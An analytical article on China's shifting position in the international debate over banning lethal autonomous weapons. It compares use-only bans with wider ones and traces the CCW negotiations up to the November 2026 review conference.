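Countries that advocate a ban want to start negotiating a treaty now, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has asked governments to stop developing, producing and using autonomous weapons. In 2018 China offered to ban only their use. Since 2024 it has supported a binding treaty, but only later, when it considers conditions right.

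The disagreement over development was more obvious in 2018, but by November 2026 the disagreement over timing mattered more in practice, because the advocates were still trying to start negotiations and had not settled which activities a treaty would forbid.

### The activities a treaty can forbid

A treaty can forbid any of several activities involving a weapon and allow the rest. These activities are researching the underlying technology, developing a particular weapon from it, producing the weapon, stockpiling it, transferring it to other countries, and using it.

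| Activity | China's 2018 proposal | Blinding-laser protocol (1995) | Landmine treaty (1997) | The Campaign's demand (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Allowed | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Development | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Production | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Stockpiling | Not mentioned, presumably allowed | Allowed | Banned, except for a few mines kept for training | Not mentioned |
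| Transfer | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Not mentioned |
| Use | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The landmine treaty, which covers mines that people set off, is a typical comprehensive ban. It also gives each member four years to destroy its stocks. The last column comes from the April 2018 statement in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged all states to adopt national laws "to prevent the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons". The statement did not mention transfer, but a ban on production would achieve little if countries could buy the weapons elsewhere.

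The laser protocol that China used as its model forbids transfer as well as use, while China's announcement mentioned only use. China may have meant to copy the whole protocol, but it does not seem to have said so.

### Is a ban on use enough?

A use-only ban is normal for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions "on the use of" certain weapons, and none of its protocols bans developing or producing a whole class of weapon. China's proposal followed that pattern, while the Campaign was asking the CCW for something it had never done.

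The laser protocol is also well regarded for banning a weapon before armies used it. It had 111 members in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on conference documents. If no army expects to use a weapon, few will pay to build it. But armies had little need for lasers that blind people permanently, since they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, so a ban on use alone would probably do less to discourage countries from building them.

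In 2018, the Campaign answered the argument that a ban on development would hamper civilian technology. Engineers and roboticists in the coalition suggested defining the weapons by two functions, selecting targets and attacking them, so that a treaty would not disrupt civilian uses of autonomy. A ban on development could then apply to complete systems that combine the two functions, without restricting navigation or image recognition. This solves most of the problem, but software that can already find and follow a vehicle may need only small changes before it can attack one.

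A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to verify than a ban on landmines, which inspectors can count, because autonomy depends on software that is easy to copy and hide. Inspectors might need to read a country's code to check that it was not developing these weapons, and governments would resist. In September 2026, at the last session of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), Turkey insisted that nothing in the group's report should require countries to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey, which opposes a binding treaty, also wanted the report to leave countries free to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". That is a much clearer written defence of development than any China seems to have published.

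A ban on use is also hard to verify, because a drone strike can look the same from the ground whether a person or a computer chose the target. Investigators might need the same code, plus records from the attack. The difficulty of verification is therefore a reason to doubt both kinds of ban, and only a modest reason to prefer the narrower one.

The main argument against a use-only ban is that a country could stockpile the weapons and then quickly break its promise not to use them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a ban of this kind. It prohibited using chemical and biological weapons in war but not making them, and several members built large stocks and reserved the right to retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. European armies largely refrained from using gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. Governments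 eventually decided that the rule was insufficient and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. This history favours the case for a wider ban, though it also shows that a ban on use can come first and lead to a stronger one.

A use-only ban would also do little to stop an arms race, because each country would see its rivals building the weapons and could not be sure they would keep their promise not to use them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that such a race was already under way and was speeding up both the development and use of autonomous weapons.

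Exports are a related problem. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's review conference, the Palestinian delegate complained that developers test such technologies mostly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, and then market them as "battle-tested". The source is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. A ban on use would stop the testing in battle if countries obeyed it, but without a rule on transfer they could still sell the weapons.

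A ban on use alone would still be worth having, because it would give commanders a clear rule and help stigmatize the weapons. But it would be weakest in a war that a country with a large stockpile of them was losing, which is when it would be most needed.

### The advocates in 2018

In April 2018, the Campaign added China to its list of countries calling for a ban. At the time, the Campaign wanted the CCW's members to agree in November to start negotiating a new protocol, and to finish it by the end of 2019. It also wanted the protocol to require meaningful human control over the selection of targets and over each attack.

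That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, the critical functions of these weapons. China had already rejected "meaningful human control" as too vague, so it differed from these countries on the treaty's central idea as well as on development.

By 2020 the Campaign's list of states calling for a ban had grown to 30. It still included China, with a note that China supported a ban on use only. This was a reasonable compromise. Leaving China out would have ignored how it differed from the United States and Russia, which opposed any new treaty, and listing it without the note would have been misleading.

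### From a ban to two tiers

The advocates have since moved towards a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC recommended this in 2021. It proposed prohibiting weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict and weapons designed or used to attack people. For the others, it proposed limits on their targets and on where and when they could be used.

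This was a smaller change for the Campaign than it might seem, because its 2018 call to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control already implied that countries could keep weapons under such control. The two-tier approach adds rules for those weapons. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the Campaign, had praised a draft text's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" in its statement to the GGE, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

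At the preparatory meeting that month, the Palestinian delegate gave one of the clearest versions of the approach. Under it, countries would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and all systems designed or used to target people, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Sri Lanka asked for similar prohibitions. Panama wanted a sixth CCW protocol with both prohibitions and restrictions.

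China's 2022 proposal also had two tiers, which it called "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons, so the main difference is now the threshold for prohibition. The advocates would prohibit a weapon for a single serious fault, while on the most natural reading China would prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics on its list.

For example, suppose a sentry gun shoots armed intruders without anyone's approval, but a guard can switch it off. The Palestinian version would ban the gun because it targets people, while China's would probably allow it as long as the country that owned it kept it under human control and obeyed the laws of war.

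### Waiting for the right conditions

China still supports a treaty in principle, but only once conditions are "ripe" (*Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024) or "mature" (*Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). Its main condition is that states first agree on what the weapons are and what the rules should cover. In a November 2025 working paper, China (2025) encouraged the GGE to continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible", but did not ask it to negotiate a treaty.

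The advocates were becoming less patient. Since 2024, the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had repeatedly revised a draft set of elements for a possible instrument. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reported that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of this text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the group's March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, counted 66 CCW members among them. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, in den Bosch warned against delay: "We will be overtaken by technological developments."

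In September 2026 the GGE met part of China's condition when it agreed by consensus on a description of the weapons and on the set of elements. The elements include keeping the weapons under responsible human command, limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and being able to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They were weaker than the advocates wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

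China welcomed the report but did not say conditions were now ripe. At the preparatory meeting on 7 September, it favoured new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for "a commonly acceptable plan of work". The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, it hoped the review conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". Those negotiations would cover the GGE's next mandate, a much smaller matter than a treaty. China did not mention a ban or a binding instrument in either statement.

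China had some grounds for thinking the question of scope was still open. The ICRC pointed out in a paper for the review conference that the GGE had restated general principles of the laws of war without agreeing on specific prohibitions. But Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same gaps and told the meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues".

China was still closer to the advocates than Russia was, because it at least supported developing new rules. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for any additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted to let each state decide what forms human control should take.

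### China's votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution. Its resolutions show where governments stand but do not create a treaty. China abstained in November 2023 when the Assembly's First Committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons.

Gerald Mako, the researcher who criticised China's definition, reports that China abstained again in November 2025. The full Assembly adopted that year's resolution on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives only these totals, so it does not show how China voted on that date. The entry also lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is probably a cataloguing error, since Russia opposes new rules and the note cites the record of a meeting other than the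 one where the Assembly voted.

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution calling on the CCW's members to begin negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

Three weeks before the review conference, China abstained on a resolution in which 163 countries called for negotiations. Abstaining fits its official position fairly well, since a country that wants a treaty later has reason not to oppose negotiations outright or demand them now. China may also have disliked some other part of the resolution.

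### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026 to decide, among other things, what the GGE should do next. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, an article in Løvold's newsletter (2026), reports that seven advocates (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the GGE negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027. The proposal did not list specific prohibitions, so it left open whether the protocol would ban development. Negotiators would have started from the elements agreed in September.

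Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee responsible for the subject, suggested a slower timetable. His draft gave negotiators until 2028, Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States wanted a document that was not legally binding. In a paper of 4 November, it argued that countries could update such a document more easily as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting to ratify a treaty. It also thought that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had said in September that it wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

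| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven advocates | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Document of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

By the conference's midpoint, the Campaign had counted 98 states in support of a treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the consensus rule gave opponents a veto. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

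The mandate that members adopted does not contain the word "negotiate", but it goes further than the previous one, which only required the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument. The group must now write the document itself and recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

In a press release reproduced by Ziegler, the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" towards "regulating the use" of autonomous weapons. The ICRC considered it a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots was disappointed. The Swiss description mentions only use, so it is closer to China's 2018 formula than to the Campaign's, but it is one government's summary and does not limit what the GGE may write.

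No published account of the conference seems to record what China said there. The result does not show China's position either, because under the consensus rule the United States' objections alone could have prevented a mandate to negotiate. The GGE, which next meets on 1 March 2027, also decides by consensus, so it cannot recommend a binding protocol in 2028 if China objects.
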